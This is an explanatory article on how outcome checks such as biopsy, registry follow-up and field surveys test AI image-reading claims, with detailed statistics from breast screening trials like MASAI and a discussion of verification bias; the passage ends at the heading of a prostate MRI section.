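# Checking what AI systems claim to see against later outcomes: biopsy, follow-up and field surveys

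## Checking what a machine says it sees by what happens later

An outcome check tests a statement about an image by finding out what was true of the thing shown, without going back to the image. For example, a doctor might take a tissue sample or wait to see whether the patient falls ill, and a surveyor might visit the place shown in a satellite photograph. Doctors have long judged scans and blood tests this way. A newer use is overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), because some image-reading systems now mark things that trained people cannot find in the same image, even when they know where to look.

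In one such case, a 63-year-old woman in Bergen, Norway, had a routine breast screening in 2019 by tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that images the breast in thin slices. She was not diagnosed with cancer at the time. In 2021 doctors found a 15-millimetre ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, ran a commercial AI model on the 2019 scan. The model gave it the highest risk score, 10, and put a red square where the tumour was later found. Three radiologists reviewed the same scan without seeing the square, but knowing the biopsy-confirmed location. They classed it as a "true negative", meaning that nothing at the cancer site warranted calling the woman back.

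The red square is a perceptual claim, a statement about the world that a person or system makes from an image or other signal. A system's overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to trust, reward or correct it. If the model had run in 2019, its overseer would have had a square, a score and a breast that looked normal.

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Its experiments used tasks at which specialists succeed and unaided laypeople fail, so someone always knew the answer. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the harder case, in which no human can accurately verify a solution or verification costs too much. Superhuman perception, which means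 reading from a signal what trained people cannot read from the same signal, is an example of the harder case. No specialist knew the answer to the 2019 scan until a pathologist provided it two years later.

One correct mark proves little, though. The Bergen study covered 46 interval cancers (cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled one). The model had marked 27 of them, 11 in the wrong place, and this was the only one of the 19 "true negatives" that it marked correctly. It may have detected a real trace of the tumour or marked the right place by chance.

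### Why a second look does not settle it

A radiologist who looks again at a puzzling AI flag may find little to support it, even when cancer is later found at that site. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied women with screen-detected cancer whose scans from two and four years earlier had both received a top-10% risk score from at least one of two AI models. Four years before diagnosis, one model had marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of 43 women and the other in 27 of 47. Two radiologists who knew the site found nothing there, or only non-specific signs, in 23 of the 26 and 24 of the 27.

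All of those women got cancer, so the sample cannot show how the same radiologists treat a false alarm. A companion study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), used the same hospital, models and reviewers to examine 120 scans that both models had placed in the top 5% of risk but that were not followed by a cancer diagnosis within six years. The radiologists rated 56 of 60 as negative when they had earlier scans for comparison, and 35 of 60 when they did not. The two studies used different cut-offs, and the reviewers knew each time which kind of case they had, so a ratio of the two sets of figures would be unreliable. Still, both correct and false flags can fall on tissue that looks normal.

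Looking again works for signs that people can see, but it is less reliable when no signs are visible. In the same companion study, 35 of the 120 cancers that screening had caught appeared as spiculated masses, which are lumps with spiky edges, and none of the 120 false alarms did.

Some of the hits on invisible cancers may also be chance, since AI models flag some healthy women too. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists 119 old Swiss scans from women with interval cancers, mixed with normal scans, without revealing where the tumours were. The panel saw no reason for further investigation in 82 of the 119. A different AI model scored 13.4% of those 82 at 50 or more out of 100, which Subelack and colleagues take as a sign that it complements human readers. But 13.4%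 of a reference population without breast cancer also scored 50 or more, according to figures from the model's vendor. At that threshold, the model flagged the 82 scans no more often than it flagged healthy women. The 82 scans could not have shown this without a comparison to women who stayed well.

Having a model mark the parts of an image behind its output does not make a second look at the image reliable either. Developers often do this with a saliency map, a coloured overlay meant to highlight the areas that most affected the output. Every technique examined in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) failed at least one of the paper's criteria for trustworthiness. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed such maps for a model that diagnoses a muscle disease.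 They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights; five fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust.

Better maps would fix inaccurate marking, but they would not have helped in Bergen, where the square was in the right place and the radiologists who examined that area still found nothing to act on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the general reason, which is that people cannot give informative feedback on examples that leave out part of the state of the world. When a machine has superhuman perception, the information may well be in the image, but the person cannot see it, so the feedback suffers in the same way.

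### Three kinds of outcome check

The remaining check is to find out what was there. In medicine and remote sensing, this means taking a tissue sample, following up over time or visiting the place.

A biopsy, or tissue sample, is the most direct check because a pathologist examines the cells, but doctors need to know where to take the sample. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Stockholm trial for women whose mammograms radiologists had passed as negative but an AI tool had scored in the top 6.9%. The tool combines signs of cancer with general risk and with how well the breast might hide a tumour, so a high score is more a reason to examine a woman further than a finding that she has a tumour. The trial used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects tumours that X-rays miss,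 to locate tissue to biopsy. Of the 559 women who had the MRI, 95 had a finding to pursue. Doctors biopsied 71 of them and found cancer in 36. They could not locate the lesion well enough to biopsy the other 24, for whom the protocol called for repeat MRI over the next two years.

Follow-up means waiting and then checking the cancer registry. It requires no biopsy and covers everyone, whether or not they were flagged, but it is less conclusive, because a tumour that appears twenty months after a scan may not have existed on the day of the scan. Moshina and colleagues suspect that most of their "true negatives" were fast-growing tumours of this sort, and 17 of the 19 were found more than a year after screening. Biopsy cannot detect overdiagnosis, which is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. The pathologist can identify the cells correctly, but once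 a surgeon has removed them, nobody can observe whether they would have caused harm.

For aerial and satellite images, the equivalent check is a field visit. Someone goes to the coordinates and records what stands or grows there, or digs if the claim is about something underground. The place may have changed since the image was taken.

A study's reference standard is whichever procedure it treats as the truth. Pathologists, registries and surveyors make mistakes too, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that an imperfect reference standard can bias every accuracy figure calculated from it.

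### What the flagged cases can and cannot tell

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a hypothetical example of a test on 1,000 people, which is useful for defining the usual measures.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among everything examined, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that prove true, 80 of 170, or 47%. This is lower than people expect from the sensitivity and specificity because 900 healthy people produce 90 false alarms, even at a specificity of 90%.

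If only the flagged people get the reference standard, the top row of the table is still complete, so the positive predictive value can still be calculated as 47%. But the overseer knows only the total of the bottom row, 830. The sensitivity is 100% if none of those 830 people has the condition and 50% if 80 of them have it, and the outcomes of the flagged people are the same in both cases.

The Stockholm trial had this problem. Its 36 cancers among 559 women show how often the AI tool's flag led to a tumour. To estimate what share of all cancers the method would catch, Salim and colleagues had to use national rates. They estimated that the screening population behind those 559 women, about 8,100 people, would ordinarily produce 57 cancers by the end of the next screening round, and 36 is 63% of 57. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it assumes the trial's volunteers resembled other women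 and that all 36 tumours would have surfaced in that time.

Checking a few of the unflagged people helps, provided the analysis accounts for how few were checked. In Alonzo's example, every flagged person gets the reference test and so does one in ten of the others, which turns up 2 missed cases and 81 healthy people. Simply pooling the reference results gives an apparent sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82 cases flagged) and an apparent specificity of 47%, when the true values are 80% and 90%. The positive predictive value is unaffected, because the choice of whom to check depended only on the flag.

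Statisticians can correct for the missing checks if they know how people were chosen for checking. This is easiest with a random audit, which checks a random sample of claims, including negative ones, so that the checked cases represent the rest. If the audit covers one unflagged person in ten, each missed case it finds stands for ten. The resulting estimate is noisy, however. If the audit had happened to find 4 missed cases instead of 2, the estimated sensitivity would have been 67%.

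Checking is harder when the condition is rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women in Germany, of whom 6.2 per 1,000 were diagnosed with breast cancer. At that rate, with the sensitivity and specificity in Alonzo's table unchanged, the positive predictive value falls from 47% to about 5%. An auditor would have to check about 700 unflagged women to find one missed cancer.

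Studies seldom give everyone the same check. Partial verification gives only some cases the reference standard and leaves the rest unchecked, while differential verification uses different checks for flagged and unflagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a well-known example, a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram, an X-ray of the vessels and the study's gold standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot over a period of time. According to the same article, using a better test for the positives than for the negatives inflates both sensitivity and specificity, whereas *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says the error can go in either direction. The second view is safer to assume in a new study, since the result depends on what the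 weaker check misses.

Carelessness only partly explains the missing results. Giving every patient the same invasive test may be unethical, and surgeons don't want to put needles into hundreds of healthy people just to complete a dataset. Still, researchers could acknowledge the missing results more often. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) reviewed three years of articles in four radiology journals and found potential verification bias in 211 of the 776 that reported sensitivity or specificity. Only 17.1% of the 211 acknowledged it.

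### Judging a claim and judging a system

An outcome can help an overseer judge one claim before acting on it, or judge the system that makes the claims. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI in general, between a mechanism that replaces human feedback in training and one that catches a false statement when the model makes it.

A registry entry from 2021 would have come too late for the woman in Bergen. To judge her red square in 2019, doctors needed a check they could run soon and at an acceptable risk, such as an MRI, followed by a biopsy if the MRI showed a target. They also needed a rule that let a flag trigger the check even when the radiologist saw nothing. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reviewed 120 interval cancers to which an AI model had given its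 top score. The model had marked the right place in 93, and 68 of those looked negative or non-specific to the reviewers. Correct flags like these go unused when radiologists can overrule them, and Koch and colleagues saw little chance of catching such cancers earlier in a programme that relies on radiologists with AI support.

Judging the system need not involve a long wait. Moshina and colleagues avoided waiting two years by running the model on old scans whose outcomes were already in the registry. No single case matters much, but the sample must include unflagged cases and women without cancer. Moshina's study looked only at cancers and did not count false alarms, so it cannot show how often a red square marks a cancer.

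The positive predictive value connects the two tasks. An overseer who knows that 47% of a system's flags prove true can assign that probability to the next flag without seeing what the system detected. A biopsy may be justified at 47%, but perhaps only a cheaper scan at 5%. The figure carries over only if the next case resembles the old ones and the system has not changed. Koch's group tested an earlier version of the Bergen model on ordinary mammograms, and 37 of its 120 top-scored interval cancers were correctly marked "true negatives". In Bergen the count was 1 of 17. The gap may have little to do with the model, because the Bergen sample was small, the images were of a different type, and Koch's reviewers could see the AI marks while Moshina's could not. Even so, these results give little reason to assume that a system's track record still holds after an update.

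Four limits apply to both uses. Outcomes arrive late, sometimes after the decision they could have informed and after the developer has replaced the system. Collecting them takes money and labour, and an invasive check can hurt the person who undergoes it. When the condition is rare, an overseer must check many cases to find even a few of the system's misses. And outcomes are often known only for the cases that someone chose to test or act on, so those cases may not represent the rest, a problem known as selective labels.

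## Breast screening: biopsy for the flagged, two years of waiting for the rest

Moshina and colleagues used old scans whose outcomes were known, but a trial that changes how radiologists read new scans has to wait for the outcomes. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled more than 100,000 women in southwest Sweden, and radiologists read half of the scans with help from AI. Doctors examined the women whom the radiologists called back, and pathologists confirmed the cancers from tissue. For the other women, the researchers waited up to two years to see who was diagnosed with cancer.

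### Sorting the scans and checking the women

The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Koch and colleagues compared the same product's markings with cancer locations. The system gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of scans receive each score.

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the MASAI trial changed this. In the AI arm, one radiologist read the scans that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the image before switching on the system's marks, which were available for scores of 8 and above. They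 were told to call back any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control arm, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

The hospital's image archive assigned each scan to an arm at random after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which arm she was in. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's scans to read. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out, so the results come from ordinary screening patients. The Stockholm MRI trial, by contrast, depended on women who agreed to an extra scan.

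The researchers excluded 19 of the remaining 105,934 women from the analysis, leaving 53,043 in the AI arm and 52,872 in the control arm.

Both arms of the trial used the same reference standards, but the standard for each woman depended on whether a radiologist had recalled her. The researchers used medical records and pathology reports from needle biopsies or surgery for recalled women, and relied on the cancer registry to identify interval cancers in the rest. This difference, called differential verification, affects some of the trial's results much more than others.

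### What the biopsies showed

Results for recalled women came quickly enough to serve as a safety check. Lång and colleagues planned to analyze the results once 80,000 women had enrolled, and they could have halted the trial if detection in the AI arm had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. They extracted the data about six weeks after enrollment reached that number and had a preliminary count roughly a week later. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 5.1 in the control arm, so the trial continued.

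*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all the women. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000), against 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control arm, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 1,110 women, against 1,027 in the control arm, but the number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 and 765. The positive predictive value of a recall was 30.5% with AI and 25.5% without it. Radiologists using AI also did 44.2% fewer readings, 61,248 against 109,692.

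These are strong results, and a pathologist identified every one of the additional cancers. But screening is meant to find cancers that would otherwise do harm, and earlier technologies have raised detection without clearly finding more of those. Lång and colleagues cite a study of older computer-aided detection software in which detection of in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. They also point out that tomosynthesis finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

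The pattern in MASAI was more encouraging than the one for the older software. The AI arm had 270 invasive cancers, compared with 217 in the control arm, and 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45. Most of the additional invasive tumours were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, was an exception to the increase, with 31 cases in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm, a gap small enough to be chance.

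None of this could show whether fewer cancers were slipping through. For that the researchers needed the women whom nobody had recalled.

### What "non-inferior" means

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report that the interval cancer rate, the trial's primary outcome, was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Specificity was 98.5% in both arms, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI compared with 73.8% without it.

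Gommers and colleagues call the interval cancer rate in the AI arm "non-inferior" in a narrow technical sense. Before the trial, the researchers decided that, given the reading saved, they would accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. At the control arm's rate, that would have been about 19 more women with interval cancer in an arm of 53,000. The AI arm would pass if the confidence interval for the ratio of the two arms' rates stayed below 1.20, and its upper end was 1.18.

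The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening does not raise interval cancers by more than a fifth, but it does not establish that the two methods are equal or that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

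Much of the news coverage was less careful. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits The Lancet as its source, presents the result as a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. The 12% is the midpoint of a range that includes no reduction. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (2026) repeats the 12% but also quotes Gommers and colleagues' warning that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

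The trial only narrowly supported even the weaker claim of non-inferiority. If the AI arm had produced exactly as many interval cancers as the control arm, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33, too high to show non-inferiority. The trial passed because the AI arm had somewhat fewer interval cancers, whether through a real benefit or luck.

### The price of a rare outcome

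The trial is imprecise despite its size because interval cancers are rare. The two rates correspond to 82 women in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm. Two counts of this size would typically differ by about 13 by chance alone, and these differed by 11.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how large a trial would have to be to settle the matter. Suppose the true rates are the ones that MASAI observed, so that *p*₁ is 0.00176 and *p*₂ is 0.00155. The number of women needed in each arm is:

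*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 holds the trial's risk of a false positive result to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first term is about 7.85, the expression in square brackets is 0.0033 and the squared difference is 0.000000044. The trial would therefore need roughly 590,000 women per arm, or nearly 1.2 million in total.

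That is eleven times as many women as MASAI enrolled. Recruiting them at MASAI's pace would take about 18 years, and the last women enrolled would need two more years of follow-up. The trial would end with about 1,950 interval cancers to compare, against MASAI's 175, and its statistical precision depends almost entirely on the number of those cancers.

Because the formula squares the difference, an effect half as big takes about four times as many women to detect. With 53,000 women per arm, MASAI had an 80% chance of demonstrating a fall in interval cancers only if AI cut them by more than a third, from 1.76 to about 1.1 per 1,000. An overseer checking whether a screening system has become slightly better or worse at avoiding misses would need even larger groups, however good the registry is.

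### Slow tumours count only if someone finds them

The sensitivity result looks more decisive than the interval cancer rate, though both come from the same women. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.031), while the fall in interval cancers was not (p = 0.41).

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The calculation leaves out any tumour that the radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms during follow-up. Finding a slow or harmless cancer by biopsy therefore raises the measured sensitivity, but missing one does not lower it if the cancer stays undiagnosed.

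Suppose two groups of women each have 80 fast-growing tumours and 20 slow ones. Radiologists find 50 of the fast tumours in each group, and the other 30 are diagnosed within two years. The first group's radiologists also find 15 of the slow tumours, and the second group's find 5. The missed slow tumours never reach the registry, so the measured sensitivities are 65 of 95, or 68%, and 55 of 85, or 65%. Counting every tumour would lower them to 65% and 55%. If the slow tumours were harmless, the first group's higher sensitivity would not benefit patients, because radiologists found 50 dangerous tumours in each group.

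In MASAI, this is clearest for in situ cancers. Radiologists using AI found about 50% more of them than those in the control arm, yet Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, reports a sensitivity for these cancers of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Only seven in situ cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI arm and four in the control arm. With so few recorded misses, sensitivity stays near 90% almost regardless of how many in situ cancers the radiologists find.

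Randomisation should have given the two arms about the same number of cancers, but the AI arm had 420 recorded cancers and the control arm had 355. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The control arm probably had enough undetected cancers at the end of follow-up to account for most of the difference of 65.

Those additional cancers account for much of the gain in sensitivity. If the AI arm had had as many interval cancers as the control arm (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%, a gain of 4.6 percentage points instead of 6.7.

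The results are more favourable to AI when the cancers are broken down by type. The table combines the screening counts from Hernström and colleagues with the interval cancers from Gommers and colleagues. "Non-luminal A" covers the invasive subtypes with a poorer outlook. The other invasive cancers are nearly all luminal A, which tends to have a better outlook.

| | AI: at screening | AI: interval | AI: total | Control: at screening | Control: interval | Control: total |
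|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, non-luminal A | 98 | 43 | 141 | 77 | 59 | 136 |
| Other invasive | 172 | 32 | 204 | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| In situ | 68 | 7 | 75 | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| All cancers | 338 | 82 | 420 | 262 | 93 | 355 |

Radiologists using AI found 21 more cancers of the aggressive subtypes at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards, so the totals with and without AI nearly match. This is what one would expect if AI had helped radiologists catch the same dangerous tumours sooner, and it is the best evidence against the suspicion that the trial merely found harmless disease. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75, against 89 without AI) and fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48).

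However, these comparisons are descriptive, without a formal test. Chance would produce a gap as wide as 43 against 59 roughly one time in nine. The three groups also overlap, since a single tumour can be large, aggressive and invasive, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

The slower-growing types, in situ and luminal A, make up 60 of the 65 additional cancers. AI support increased detection of both without a corresponding drop in interval cancers of those types, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*. Some of the additional detections may be overdiagnosis. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common in situ cancer, and 12 of the 21 additional cases were of the highest grade, which is likely to become invasive.

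Later screening rounds could help distinguish between the two explanations. If AI found slow tumours early, the AI arm should have fewer cancers left to find in the next rounds, and the control arm's total should catch up. If it found tumours that would never have caused symptoms, the gap should last, at least until radiologists found similar tumours in the control arm. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next round.

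In the meantime, the interval cancer rate is the safer comparison. Its denominator is the number of women screened, so finding harmless tumours cannot improve it, and both arms had the same follow-up. Some interval cancers started growing after the scan, and no reader could have found them, so each arm's measured sensitivity, including the 80.5% figure, is lower than its true sensitivity. Randomisation should spread those tumours evenly between the arms, so comparing their interval cancer rates is still fair.

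### The radiologists' part in the result

MASAI tested radiologists working with an AI system. The radiologists made every recall decision and often disagreed with the system. In the AI arm, 7.2% of scans scored 10, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of women. Even in the top 1% group, where they were instructed to recall women unless the finding was obviously false, they recalled 38.9%.

In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, Transpara placed 490 scans in the top group. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, and 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues report the positive predictive value of these recalls as 72%, but that figure covers only women whom the system flagged and a radiologist also recalled. For the system's flag alone, the analysis shows only that the positive predictive value was at least 28% (136 of 490). The 301 women who were not recalled had no immediate work-up,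 so verification was also partial here. Some of them may have had tumours, which the researchers would learn of only if they surfaced later.

The Stockholm trial deals with rejected flags more directly, because Salim and colleagues randomly assigned the flagged women to have an MRI or not. The MRI scans and the biopsies that followed give an early answer about whether the women scanned have cancer. The trial will also compare how many advanced cancers each group develops over 27 months, and the group without MRI will show what happens when nobody acts on the flag.

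The radiologists in MASAI may also have changed how they used the system during the trial. The gain in detection was 20% in the early analysis and 29% in the full one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the system and perhaps came to trust it more as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. If so, their experience was one-sided, because they would have learned nothing from a flag they dismissed unless a cancer surfaced later.

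The trial was designed to make use of radiologists' reactions to the system's scores. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make readers less inclined to raise false alarms and a high score to make them less inclined to overlook a tumour. The results therefore depend on how these readers, who were moderately to highly experienced and worked at a single reading centre, used the scores, and they may not hold in other settings. In a statement reproduced by ecancer, Gommers says that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". To study the system itself, Lång's team is running the same version on the control arm's scans. Radiologists saw no scores for those women, so the system did not influence who was recalled.

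Other prospective studies have found smaller gains in detection. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports a 10.4% increase over human-only review in a British trial of a different system, MIA. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites increases of 17% and 18% from studies that did not randomise women.

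An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, had a very different design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result, while the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore compare several combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. According to Hernström and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI detected about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

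Comparing readers on the same women removes chance differences between groups, so it needs fewer women to measure detection. But it cannot give each combination of readers its own interval cancer rate, because each woman is either recalled or not and has only one later history. MASAI needed separate arms and years of follow-up to find out what happens after each way of reading.

### A result for software that had moved on

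The first woman entered MASAI on 12 April 2021, and the primary outcome was published at the end of January 2026, four years and nine months later. Enrolment took 20 months, and following up the last women took another two years. The researchers then allowed six months for diagnoses to reach the registry. Analysis and publication took the rest of the time.

By then version 1.7.0 was no longer the newest. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* that version 2.1, which has a changed architecture and more varied training data, became available for clinical use in December 2024, the month MASAI's follow-up ended. The Lancet paper therefore established how radiologists had performed with a system that its maker had already replaced.

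Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018 with known outcomes. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% and the new one to 93.5%. The new version did no better on the 200 interval cancers, giving a 10 to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old one.

The two versions gave the top score to similar numbers of interval cancers, but the new one raised 23 to that score and lowered 24 that had been there before. It also lowered 11 of the cancers found at screening, and it gave the top score to 31.4% of the radiologists' past false alarms, up from 25.2%. In a programme run like MASAI, the new version would change which women get a second reader. Larsen and colleagues think it might raise detection further but consider its net benefit unknown.

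MASAI's result is still useful. Lång and colleagues argue that differences between AI systems will probably matter less than differences between radiologists, and the idea of giving high-risk scans a second reader does not depend on one version. But a trial that took nearly five years cannot be repeated for every update, so the researchers plan to store MASAI's mammograms and run new versions on them, using the trial's outcomes as the reference.

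Reusing the stored outcomes would avoid most of the waiting, but it would test only the software, not how radiologists respond to it. The outcomes also depend on which women the radiologists recalled during the trial. If a new version flags a slow-growing tumour in a woman they did not recall, and she was not diagnosed within two years, the correct flag will count as a false alarm.

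## Prostate MRI: what is learned when every patient is biopsied

Many men with a negative prostate scan get no later check for cancer. Testing usually starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that is often raised in men with prostate cancer. Men with a raised level then have an MRI scan, which a radiologist scores from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer. Those who score 3 or more normally have a biopsy, and most who score 1 or 2 do not. In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) report that about 33%, 67% and 59% of the men in three recent trials had neither a biopsy nor a follow-up result to show whether the radiologist was right.

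Verification is partial when few men with a negative scan have a biopsy. Researchers can estimate the missing results from those few, or they can biopsy everyone, as one British study did. Its results give an idea of how far off the estimates can be.

### Filling in the missing biopsies

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an invented cancer screening study of 500 people. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy to the 100 with abnormal scans, and 75 agree. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway.

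| | All | Biopsied | Disease found | No disease found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Calculating sensitivity and specificity from only the 115 people who had a biopsy gives misleading figures, because this group includes three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal ones. In this group, 50 of the 55 people with disease had an abnormal scan, a sensitivity of 91%, and 35 of the 60 without disease had a normal scan, a specificity of 58%.

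The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, works on each row separately. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had the disease (50 of 75). If the same share holds for all 100 people with abnormal scans, about 67 have the disease and 33 do not. Among the biopsied people with normal scans, the share was 12.5% (5 of 40), which gives 50 with the disease and 350 without it among all 400.

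This gives an estimated 117 people with the disease, of whom 67 had an abnormal scan, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. Of the 383 people without it, 350 had a normal scan, so the corrected specificity is 91%. The correction reverses the earlier result, in which the scan seemed sensitive but not very specific.

In general, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of people with abnormal and normal scans, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the shares of biopsied people in each group who have the disease. Then:

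sensitivity = *n*₁*p*₁ / (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂)

specificity = *n*₂(1 − *p*₂) / [*n*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *n*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The correction assumes that, within each scan result, the people who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The assumption holds if doctors choose the 40 at random, but they are more likely to choose people who worry them for some other reason, such as a family history of cancer. If only 5% of the other 360 people with normal scans have the disease, the scan missed 23 cases rather than 50, and its sensitivity is 74%, but the correction still gives 57%. Statisticians can adjust for the doctors' reasons only if those reasons were recorded.

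### One patient can change the answer

The correction is fragile even when the assumption holds, because each diagnosis among the 40 counts for ten. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the sensitivity for smaller numbers of diagnoses:

| Disease found among the 40 | Estimated cases missed in all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
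| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Chance alone could easily produce 2 diagnoses instead of 5. Cronin and Vickers give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 27% for the share of people in this group who have the disease.

They also simulated a study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, in which about a tenth of the participants received the reference test. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The true AUC was 0.750. Across 2,000 runs, the corrected values averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of only 100 people who all received the reference test would have been about as precise.

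Published studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 received the reference examination, which found no disease in those who had tested negative. A single missed case among them would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 14,273 participants found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its sensitivity of 65% by only about three percentage points. The stability of the corrected figure depends on how many missed cases the researchers find, and that number is small when the test is good.

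Cronin and Vickers cite a prostate cancer study of the PSA blood test that counted no missed cancers among men under 60 with the lowest PSA levels, because the few biopsies in that group had found none. In a different trial, doctors biopsied men whatever their PSA level. Using that trial's data, Cronin and Vickers suggest that well over 100 of the roughly 2,300 men in the low-PSA group may have had cancer.

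### PROMIS: a biopsy whatever the scan showed

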